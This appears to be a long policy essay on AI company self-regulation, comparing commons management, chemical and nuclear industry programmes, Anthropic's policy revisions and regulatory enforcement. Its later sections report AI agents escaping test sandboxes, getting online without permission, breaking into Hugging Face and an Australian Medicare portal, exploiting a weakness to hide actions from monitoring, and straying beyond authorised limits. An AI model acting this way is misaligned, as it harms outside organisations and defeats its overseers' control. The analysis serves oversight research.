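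These figures don't show what would happen if a government changed one condition. Good institutions may be a result of success as well as a cause of it, and they can also be a response to trouble. A study of 95 forests in India found guards more often where the forest was in poor condition, probably because villagers hired them to deal with the problem. The coding also required judgement, and the reviewers did not have two people code every case. They worked at Indiana University, where Ostrom taught, but tried to limit bias by following each study's own conclusions.

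Cox and colleagues discuss critics who think the principles are too rigid. Herders in the Sahel, for example, negotiate access to overlapping pastures as conditions change and don't need a fixed boundary. In one district of Zimbabwe, people preferred to spend time reaching consensus rather than impose sanctions. Other critics accept that users should take part in making rules, but warn that powerful neighbours or officials can control a meeting that looks open to everyone.

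### The chemical industry regulates itself

Companies sometimes share a reputation they need to protect, much as fishers share a stock of fish. In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the whole chemical industry came under suspicion. The industry's main American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 (Lenox 2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*). Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety. Jennifer Nash found that such codes emerge in industries that the public and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe, a description that would also fit frontier AI.

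Lenox identifies three problems with such programmes. Careless firms may join to benefit from the other members' good reputation (adverse selection). Members may do less than they promised (moral hazard). Firms that stay out can benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it (free riding). Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had already found collective-action problems in Responsible Care.

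King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested the American programme by comparing members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, using the toxic emissions that factories must report to the federal government. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and by some measures they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. Other differences between the two groups may have affected the comparison, but if the programme had made a large difference, members should have improved at least somewhat faster.

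The industry as a whole did become cleaner. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. The programme's defenders replied that the codes he had studied were out of date and that a new, mandatory security programme included outside checks. Basta, writing in the trade press, later praised Responsible Care's compulsory compliance and auditing. The later version may well work better, but the 2000 study can't show whether it does.

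King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) lists three things that the more effective self-regulation programmes share: pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members; impartial checks, often by third parties; and a forum for changing the rules. A trade association can also expel members, although competition law may limit what it can require of them.

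### Nuclear operators and a regulator

American nuclear operators regulated themselves under a stronger threat. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees called his study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all the operators. The book is a detailed case study of one industry, based largely on interviews and documents, and unlike King and Lenox's study it has no comparison group.

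The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sent experienced staff from other plants to inspect each member plant, graded it, and discussed the grades privately with the companies' chief executives. Executives disliked looking careless in front of their peers. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s, though new equipment, training and federal rules also contributed.

The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of peer pressure. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In 1987, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a letter severely criticising the company's management, and senior executives left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the regulator had closed the plant.

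In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, including some that had promised to police themselves and report their own violations. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor records were less likely to keep it.

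A company that volunteers probably wants to improve, and regular inspections help it stay motivated when money is tight. A company that signs only to escape a penalty has less reason to continue once the threat has passed. The study was not an experiment, so the closely inspected facilities may have differed from the others in other ways. Even so, it suggests that inspectors should watch companies that have made safety promises rather than reward them by staying away.

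### Whether support from above is necessary

Self-made rules do not always seem to need support from above. Valencia's farmers enforced their own rules for centuries. In Alicante, another Spanish irrigation system, users lacked full recognition from 1739 to 1840 and again from 1930 to 1950, but Ostrom still classed their institution as robust. In the 2010 review, governments challenged the right of ten communities to organise, and three of them still managed their resource successfully.

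The evidence that support helps is much better. Communities with recognition succeeded more than twice as often as those without it, and the California basins recovered only after a court got involved. Support must also suit the people it is meant to help. When Nepal nationalised village forests to protect them, villagers who thought they had lost control began to overuse them. In 1978, the government started returning forests to the villages, with encouraging results.

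The case for outside pressure is stronger for companies, but it doesn't prove that such pressure is necessary. Responsible Care did poorly without sanctions, INPO did better with a regulator behind it, and inspections helped facilities keep their promises. A voluntary programme might still work if customers, insurers or the industry itself punished violations. But a company that wants others to rely on its promises alone should be able to explain what would take the regulator's place.

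### What carries over to AI

Ostrom also expects users to improve their own rules under a government that takes no interest, provided that certain conditions hold. The group is small and stable, its members trust one another and value the resource's future, information is easy to get, and rules are easy to enforce. New rules would also affect members in similar ways, and most members agree that they will suffer without them. There are few frontier developers, but as rivals in a race they do poorly on most of the other conditions.

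The most important difference is who gets hurt. Ostrom left out cases in which users could do major harm to outsiders, so her examples can't show that a group will protect them. Chemical and nuclear plants, like frontier models, can endanger outsiders. Their history is therefore a better guide to AI than the history of Valencia's irrigation, although the evidence from these plants is thinner.

A small group can find it easier to agree, but protection against a catastrophe can be a weakest-link good, meaning that the least careful participant sets the level of protection for everyone. Suppose twelve developers each faced 25 tempting decisions a year and broke their rules at the same rate as Castellón's farmers, 0.8% of the time. Together they would commit two or three breaches a year (300 × 0.008 = 2.4). Castellón's canals could keep working despite 200 thefts a year, but a single breach at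 a developer might be enough to cause a disaster.

Breaches are also harder to see in AI than at a canal or in a harbour. A developer can test a rival's released model for weak safeguards, since anyone can buy access, but it can't see whether the rival skipped a test or uses a riskier model internally.

AI also leaves less time to learn. The Raymond Basin lawsuit took seven years, which is longer than company safety frameworks have existed. The basin stayed much the same in that time, so the engineers' measurements were still useful when the judge ruled. Evidence about an AI model may be out of date by the time a court or trade association has decided how to respond.

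Water users could often repair their mistakes. After years of overpumping, managers of the West and Central basins restored water levels and built a barrier of fresh water to keep out the sea. AI developers can repair some of their mistakes too, for example by fixing a jailbreak or withdrawing a model from sale. Trial and error is a reasonable way to improve rules for such mistakes, but a poor way to decide how well to guard a model's weights, because the developer can't get every copy back once thieves have copied them.

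## Whether AI companies have kept their own rules

Chemical and nuclear companies kept their promises better when someone outside the industry monitored them. Frontier AI developers have had written safety rules since 2023, so there is now a record of whether they have kept to those rules.

There is a simple argument for expecting AI companies to have a poor record of keeping their own rules. Strict safety rules cost money and rivals don't have to adopt them, so a company that keeps them falls behind. The company can also rewrite its rules whenever it likes. By this reasoning, it will relax a strict rule at about the time the rule starts to require something expensive, unless a higher authority objects.

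An amendment alone doesn't prove this argument right, because developers learn more about their models each year and a rule that never changed would soon be a bad one. The record contains some stronger evidence for the argument, where companies loosened rules just as those rules were about to hurt their interests, and some evidence against it, where companies made large sacrifices they could have avoided.

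### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest history. The 2023 version sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic described the second and third levels in detail and left later levels for when it knew more. The company would pause if a model became dangerous enough to need the next level before the safeguards were ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still presented the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, with the escape clause about reckless competitors in a footnote.

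The table follows the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The last column is a judgement about whether each change required more or less of the company.

| Version | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A written case replaces fixed tests; testing every six months, not three; new threshold for AI research | Mostly looser |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
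| 2.2, May 2025 | Level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause; strictest safeguards become advice to the industry; regular Risk Reports | Looser on safeguards, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Research threshold means twice the progress, not twice the output per researcher | Slightly looser |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
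| 3.3, May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI that only keeps progress from slowing doesn't meet the research threshold; Anthropic must disclose redactions | Mixed |

Three of these changes came around the time a rule would have burdened Anthropic. The first followed a review of the policy's initial year, in which Anthropic found four lapses. Besides running the late round of tests mentioned earlier, it had changed its tests of model autonomy without updating the policy. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, the tests weren't designed to show the safety margin the policy required, which had to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged that none of this made its models noticeably riskier. Version 2.0 then doubled the testing interval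 and dropped the sixfold margin because nobody could measure it with confidence. That reason is sensible, but it also means Anthropic had committed for a year to a margin it couldn't reliably measure.

The second change came in May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its level 3 safeguards. Until then, the security standard had required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, so the company could meet the standard even if a skilled employee could steal a model's weights. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to lead to this. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic made it only when the standard was about to apply, although it could have done so at any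 time in the previous year and a half.

The third case is the closest fit. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company had to write a detailed argument that it had controlled the risks. Two weeks after Anthropic hesitantly concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of that threshold, version 3.0 removed it. The remaining threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, was much further off.

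Anthropic had been working on the rewrite for about a year, so it can't have been a sudden reaction to Opus 4.6. The company had also promised a sabotage report for each more capable model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, so in practice it did some of the work the old rule would have required, though it no longer had to.

In version 3.0, Anthropic mostly relaxed promises about safeguards it hadn't yet built. Williams and Freund, who are critical of other parts of the rewrite, stress that it lowered none of the safeguards already in use. The classifiers that screen for weapons content have run since May 2025, and Anthropic says it has kept improving them. It is much easier to keep a classifier that is already part of the product and that customers are used to than to fulfill a promise to protect a future model from a foreign intelligence service.

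### Three reasons for dropping the pause

When it published version 3.0, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends.

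When the evidence was uncertain, Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but it complained that such evidence didn't persuade anyone else. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, rivals and governments would see the danger and act too. The uncertainty explains why the thresholds failed to alert the industry, but it is a weaker reason for dropping the commitment to pause training. A company can still choose to treat doubt as danger, as Anthropic did in May 2025, though it gives up much more when the remedy is to stop training.

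The second reason was political. The original policy assumed that governments would be ready to help by the time models needed the most demanding safeguards. But Anthropic wrote that governments had come to put competitiveness and growth first, and that safety had yet to gain "meaningful traction at the federal level". This was a fair description of Washington in February 2026, though by the company's own account the frameworks had helped to shape laws in California, New York and the EU. If the political climate justified dropping the pause, a better climate should be a reason to restore it, but version 3.4 contains no such promise. Its competitor clauses would tighten Anthropic's rules only if the company had a clear lead or its rivals became more careful.

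Anthropic's third reason was that some safeguards are impossible for a company to build alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which ranks security from level 1 to level 5. RAND concluded that level 5, meant to stop the most capable governments, isn't currently possible and will probably need help from national security agencies. However, the next step in Anthropic's old policy corresponded to level 4. Williams and Freund find that Anthropic moved this standard from its commitments to its advice for the industry. RAND's conclusion about level 5 doesn't show that level 4 was impossible, although level 4 would have been costly and might have meant a long delay.

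Anthropic could have avoided the problem by defining the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them. The company says it rejected that option because loose definitions would have defeated the purpose of the policy. They would also have been much harder for the public to notice than the removal of a promise.

### Broken promise or honest correction

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, accepts that the company let people think it had bound itself. He defends the change mainly as a way to fix design flaws, and doesn't consider the poor prospects for regulation a recent development. He thinks a rigid promise makes it harder to do the wrong thing later only if the people who wrote it predicted the future correctly, and otherwise makes it harder to do the right thing.

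Security is his example of mixed results. The push to meet level 3 led to useful work, but much of the effort went into a few prominent measures, such as limits on how much data can leave the company's systems. He worries that ordinary security got too little attention. Later events give this some support. In November 2026, Anthropic reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. However, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI tools were finding problems on this scale throughout the industry.

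Karnofsky also thinks a company that paused alone, on inconclusive evidence, would look as if it were raising a false alarm. He never expected these policies to produce a voluntary pause of any length. He wanted them to make companies work harder on safeguards, try out measures that lawmakers could later adopt, and build agreement about the risks.

Another part of the defence is that strict rules can discourage honesty. Williams and Freund explain that if crossing a threshold means a very expensive safeguard or a pause, the company has a reason to decide that its model hasn't crossed it. A strict rule can then weaken without any change to its text, because the people who apply it stop finding that it applies. Anthropic's later conduct fits this account, since it declared the research threshold met only once crossing it no longer threatened to stop its work. But companies also have legal reasons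 to be frank about risks when they sell shares.

Williams and Freund first reacted fairly negatively to the rewrite, but changed their minds after a closer look. They still think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and they doubt that a report in which it admits high risk while justifying a release would have the same effect.

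Other critics accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. Williams and Freund report that some of them say the company made the commitment look firmer than it was and didn't correct people who took it at face value. The charge is only partly right, because Anthropic withdrew the promise before reaching the point where its policy would have required a pause. That difference may be little comfort to anyone who had relied on the promise, such as an employee who turned down another job.

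The promise has since reappeared in a looser form. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), chief executive Amodei writes that he thinks AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find out that it was wrong. The thresholds and tests in the 2023 policy were meant to answer that question. They worked badly, but an outsider could at least ask whether a model had passed them.

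### What the scorecards measured

Researchers have also tried to measure whether companies keep their promises to governments. Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more signed later. They promised, among other things, to test their models before release, protect model weights and report publicly on what their systems can do. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies against a detailed rubric in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero.

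Wang and her colleagues counted only what companies had made public. A company with excellent security that disclosed nothing about it would score zero, so the 17% may mostly reflect secrecy. But a public promise is less useful if the public can't tell whether the company has kept it.

The Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework is easier to check. Sixteen companies signed it originally, and four joined later. Williams and Freund counted twelve published frameworks more than a year after the deadline, so at most three fifths of the signatories had kept the pledge by then.

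In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues rated twelve of the frameworks that companies published under the Seoul pledge, using 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%. Hardly any framework stated in numbers how much risk the company would accept, or named a capability at which it would stop development. The second omission is striking given what the signatories had promised in Seoul. The raters used a demanding standard, and a low score means that a framework required little of the company, not that the company ignored it.

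The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, publishes broader grades. For its December 2025 index, a panel of independent experts judged eight companies on 35 indicators, from risk assessment to information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers got a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI much more capable than today's. Because the index grades safety in general, a company could keep every promise it made and still get a low grade.

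All three ratings describe companies as they were in 2025 or earlier, before Anthropic dropped its pause and before any developer stopped training over safety. Anthropic also publishes its own account of its voluntary commitments, which it updated in July 2026. It organizes the account by theme because the pledges overlap so much, but this makes it harder to see whether the company has missed any one of them.

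Anthropic's record on its newer, non-binding goals is good so far. Within six weeks of publishing version 3.0, it met two goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap by launching long-shot security research and finishing an internal report on how long to keep data. In October it met a third, on finding jailbreaks, almost three months early. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would meet that goal when it set it, so the goal wasn't trivial. Still, a company that chooses its own goals and judges its own results can be expected to meet most of them.

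### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence against the pessimistic argument is that developers held back their own models in 2026, even though no law required it and they lost something by doing so.

| Announced | Company | What it held back | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run | The large run went ahead on 28 August |
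| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and its riskier training environments | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and most other use of its most capable models | Training resumed on 1 October |
| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved the release |
| November | Anthropic | Training of its next model | Delayed to January or later |

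*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI's first pause came after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI also moved resources to safety work. Anthropic had found that its own models had broken into outside organisations during tests, and it described its pause in a post on 31 August.

In September an OpenAI model that was supposed to be training without internet access got online. The company stopped training again and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems. They found weaknesses in almost every service that had kept a limited connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and now trains its most capable models with no internet access, which it says will continue until it has adequate safeguards. Reuters reported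 that OpenAI had also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that, by OpenAI's count, the September pause lasted eleven days. The public learned that it had ended only on 23 October, three weeks after training restarted. OpenAI had decided by itself that its defences were good enough. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that OpenAI told the evaluators it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards,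 but that they hadn't verified the repairs.

Anthropic's delay in November is different because no accident preceded it. Amodei announced that the company would start training its next model in January instead of November, so that it could better protect the weights and make the model follow human intentions and values more reliably. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a halt to the general release of new advanced models as well, while Mathur describes only a delay in training. A halt to releases would be the bigger sacrifice because the company would lose sales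 now rather than in several months.

A six-week delay is meaningful in this industry. Amodei estimates that leading American companies are a few months apart and that America leads China by six to twelve months. If a rival is three months behind, Anthropic has given up about half its lead over that rival. It has given up between a ninth and a quarter of its lead over China.

### Why the companies stopped

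Company rules partly explain OpenAI's pauses. After its August warning, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its tighter controls, according to Reuters. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development at the "Critical" level, so the framework seems to have worked as intended. The September pause is harder to trace to a rule, because a model had got out of its enclosure and the framework has no category for loss of control.

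Anthropic's policy also doesn't seem to have required the November delay. One of its delay clauses requires a clear lead, which Anthropic hardly had if, as Amodei says, the leading companies are often only months apart. This year's incidents don't suggest that the other clause applied either. The company was free under its rules to delay or not.

Public exposure is a good explanation for what OpenAI did in August. Hugging Face had announced the attack on it before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI had little chance of dealing with the matter quietly. Exposure explains September less well, because counting back eleven days from 1 October puts the start of the pause at about 20 September, several days before the public heard of the escape, although OpenAI may at first have stopped only the training run involved. After the summer, however, OpenAI knew what would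 happen if a second escape became public and it had carried on as usual.

Fear of regulation is the hardest cause to isolate, because everyone involved had reason to feel it by the autumn. California sued OpenAI in November, after both of the company's training pauses, so the suit can't have caused them, but OpenAI could have expected one like it. Anthropic announced its delay a few weeks after an election in which voters showed their distrust of AI. Criticism of Anthropic had also grown. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic wasn't a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people protested outside the company's offices on the day its shares began trading. Nolan describes their main demand as a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors.

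The pauses also happened close together, so each company risked less by pausing. While OpenAI's training was on hold in August, Anthropic had stopped some of its own, so neither could get far ahead of the other.

Investors didn't punish Anthropic for the November delay either. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, a gain of roughly $90 billion at the company's recent value of around $1.3 trillion. That is far more than six weeks of work could have cost. A single day's trading is weak evidence, shareholders may have liked other things in the announcement, and Amodei called the company's delays costly. But the rise suggests that the first step of the pessimistic argument is too simple. A short delay that reassures customers and officials may pay for itself, at least in a year when several models have escaped. Investors are less likely to welcome an open-ended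 pause.

The argument therefore holds for some rules but not others. Companies have kept the safeguards they could afford, and they have stopped for days or weeks when something went wrong, but they have given up promises to stop for as long as it takes. The 2023 pause commitment was meant to apply before an accident, while all but one of this year's interruptions came after an accident or a bad test result. The exception is Anthropic's delay in November, which will be better evidence if the work isn't finished in January and the company extends the delay.

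### Companies that ask for rules

Several people who write these voluntary rules now say the rules aren't enough. In June 2026, after tests of Claude Mythos Preview had shown how much damage a frontier model might do to computer security, Amodei wrote that transparency laws and the other measures Anthropic had supported "are not enough", though they had felt like all that was possible. In a July letter called "Pacing the Frontier", AI company employees asked for rules set above the company level.

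In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. Companies would give resident evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would together govern the speed of development, and the United States would seek cooperation with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, and OpenAI followed. Amodei thinks voluntary rules should spread this way, through a "Race to the Top" in which a company shows that a safe practice is workable and others copy it to attract staff and customers. Rivals do sometimes match a stricter rule without being forced to. As Anthropic points out, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also adopted frameworks within months of its first one.

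Companies more readily keep promises that demand little of them, but even those can weaken. Less than three months after the pledge, thezvi judges that the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them everything an employee would see. He thinks the companies mean well but have found full access burdensome and awkward because they have trade secrets to protect. If he is right, the newest promise has already weakened a little without any change to its text.

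In October, Anthropic promised to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Amodei set out an early version six weeks later. He wants a law that requires risk assessments, independent tests and resident evaluators, limits recursive self-improvement and slows frontier AI development. The law would let regulators block the release or training of a model if the risks were unacceptable. That goes further than OpenAI's June proposals, under which federal evaluators could not stop a release. He also wants the federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed, and opposes using it to weaken companies' liability for harm. thezvi quotes him as saying that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

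Calling for regulation isn't always a sacrifice, as the earlier worked example showed, because a limit on the pace of AI development also helps whoever is ahead when it takes effect. Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In thezvi's view, Amodei should say whether he would support a pause that included China.

Amodei suggests that the law should make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. In the meantime, Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period on its own, roughly a sixth to a quarter of the proposed length. The difference is a rough measure of how much competition holds a company back.

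## What responsive oversight requires

Responsive oversight is supervision by a higher authority that can learn of a problem, decide on it in time, impose a consequence and change the rule afterwards. Amodei, for example, wants regulators to be able to block a dangerous release, but they can use that power only if they know about the danger.

A weakness in one of these abilities limits the others. Suppose a regulator hears of 80% of serious incidents, decides on 80% of those in time, and imposes a consequence in 80% of those decisions. It then deals with only about half of all serious incidents (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). If it hears of only 10%, it can't deal with more than 10%, however large its fines. A government should usually start by improving its weakest ability.

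In 2026, AI agents that companies were training or testing entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. OpenAI's cases are the best documented, though Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In these cases, governments were weakest at finding out about the problem.

### The enforcement pyramid

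Ayres and Braithwaite treated enforced self-regulation as a middle step between trust and command. They also arranged a regulator's penalties as a pyramid. At the wide base, inspectors persuade companies to fix problems. Above that come a warning letter, a civil fine and criminal prosecution. Near the top, the regulator suspends a company's licence, and at the top it revokes the licence, which removes the company from the market.

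A regulator starts at the bottom of the pyramid, moves up if the company won't cooperate, and comes back down when it does. Most cases should end at the bottom, because the company knows the regulator can move up. Starting with heavy fines would give companies a reason to hide their problems. Ostrom's principle of graduated sanctions has a similar logic, although the farmers and fishers she studied rarely needed sanctions as severe as those at the top of the pyramid.

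Regulators need mid-level penalties because officials rarely use extreme ones. Suppose the developer of Heron, the fictional model from earlier sections, reports an incident three weeks late. If the regulator can only send a letter or ban the model, the developer can safely ignore the letter, because officials are very unlikely to take a popular product away from millions of people over a late report. Even if a ban would cost the developer $10 billion, a 1 in 10,000 chance of one has an expected cost of only $1 million. A $50 million fine that the regulator imposes half the time has an expected cost of $25 million, so it deters more than the ban does.

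If officials have no sanction stronger than a fine, a company that has decided not to cooperate can pay and carry on, especially if fines are as low as California's. Their warnings also aren't very persuasive.

| Step | US federal government | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Voluntary tests and pledges | Hearings and requests | Talks with the AI Office |
| Compulsory questions | General investigative powers | Attorney General's investigations | Requests for documents and access to models |
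| Fine | None written for frontier AI | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
| Order to change conduct | Mostly through general consumer law | Through the courts, under older laws | The Commission can require safeguards |
| Removal from the market | No general power | None under SB 53 | Withdrawal or recall |

Only the EU has every step, and its enforcement powers over these models are four months old. The US federal government has the base and little above it. Even state lawmakers who had written binding laws had to fall back on persuasion. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in September, after the attack on Hugging Face, three state lawmakers, including those who wrote California's and New York's frontier AI laws, asked the leading companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact.

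### The attack on Hugging Face

The table compares how news of the two best-known cases spread. The intervals count from the day the agents got in.

| Who knew | Hugging Face | Australia's Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI knew its agents had done it | 20 July (9 days) | By 12 August (up to 55 days) |
| The organisation knew of a breach | By 16 July, from its own monitoring | After OpenAI's email of 10 September (84 days) |
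| Other authorities knew | By 20 July, when Hugging Face had contacted the FBI | 19 September (93 days) |
| The public knew | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 24 September (98 days) |

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a team inside the company noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages it shouldn't have been able to send, and that some agents had got online without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant these findings were, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. A regulator who heard about the agents in late May would have had about six weeks to ask questions before the attack.

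Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it without knowing who was behind it. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's agents had used and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

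OpenAI then told the public quickly, though apparently no American law on AI required it to. Jonathan Snow, an official at California's emergency office, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. LawAI considers it "far from clear" that the breach would have triggered any of the three state laws on frontier AI, two of which weren't yet in force. California already had a confidential channel for incident reports, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, so the problem was the definition of an incident.

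The federal rules that OpenAI proposed in June would have had a similar gap. Under them, companies would report critical incidents "involving deployed models", but the model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A federal test before public release would have missed it for the same reason. But the proposal also includes regular outside assessments of how companies use and monitor their models internally, and these might have found the problem if one had taken place between May and July.

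OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine what its agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, which excluded the earlier breakouts in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report.

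Fortune (2026) reports criticism of both the narrow scope and the short visit. The complaint about scope is more serious. OpenAI first planned two days but twice invited the investigators back when they needed better data, and METR writes that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But the investigation excluded the warning from May, so its report can't help the people who most need to know why nobody acted on it. The main source on that question is OpenAI's own account, which METR and Redwood did not check.

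METR also admits to a conflict of interest. Its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't have to worry about future invitations. Aviation has such investigators, and METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of incidents like this one.

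Washington responded more slowly. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. Senate committees normally need majority support to demand documents, so he will have less power once Democrats take control in January. On 30 September, an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. According to Axios, that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, but it generally can't fine a company for an unfair or deceptive practice until the company has violated an order against that practice. No findings from either inquiry are public.

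The most serious consequence so far is California's lawsuit, filed four months after the attack under laws that have nothing to do with AI.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case was less serious, but the failures in reporting were worse. During an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent got into the non-public part of a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for the Medicare health insurance scheme. It saw aggregate statistics and file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The Australian government called the effects relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

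OpenAI found the breach while searching its records after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but took another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. It then emailed an address where the public can report security flaws. The email arrived at 2:42 in the morning on 10 September, 84 days after the access. (The interval is 83 days on an Australian calendar, because it was already 19 June there when the agent got in.)

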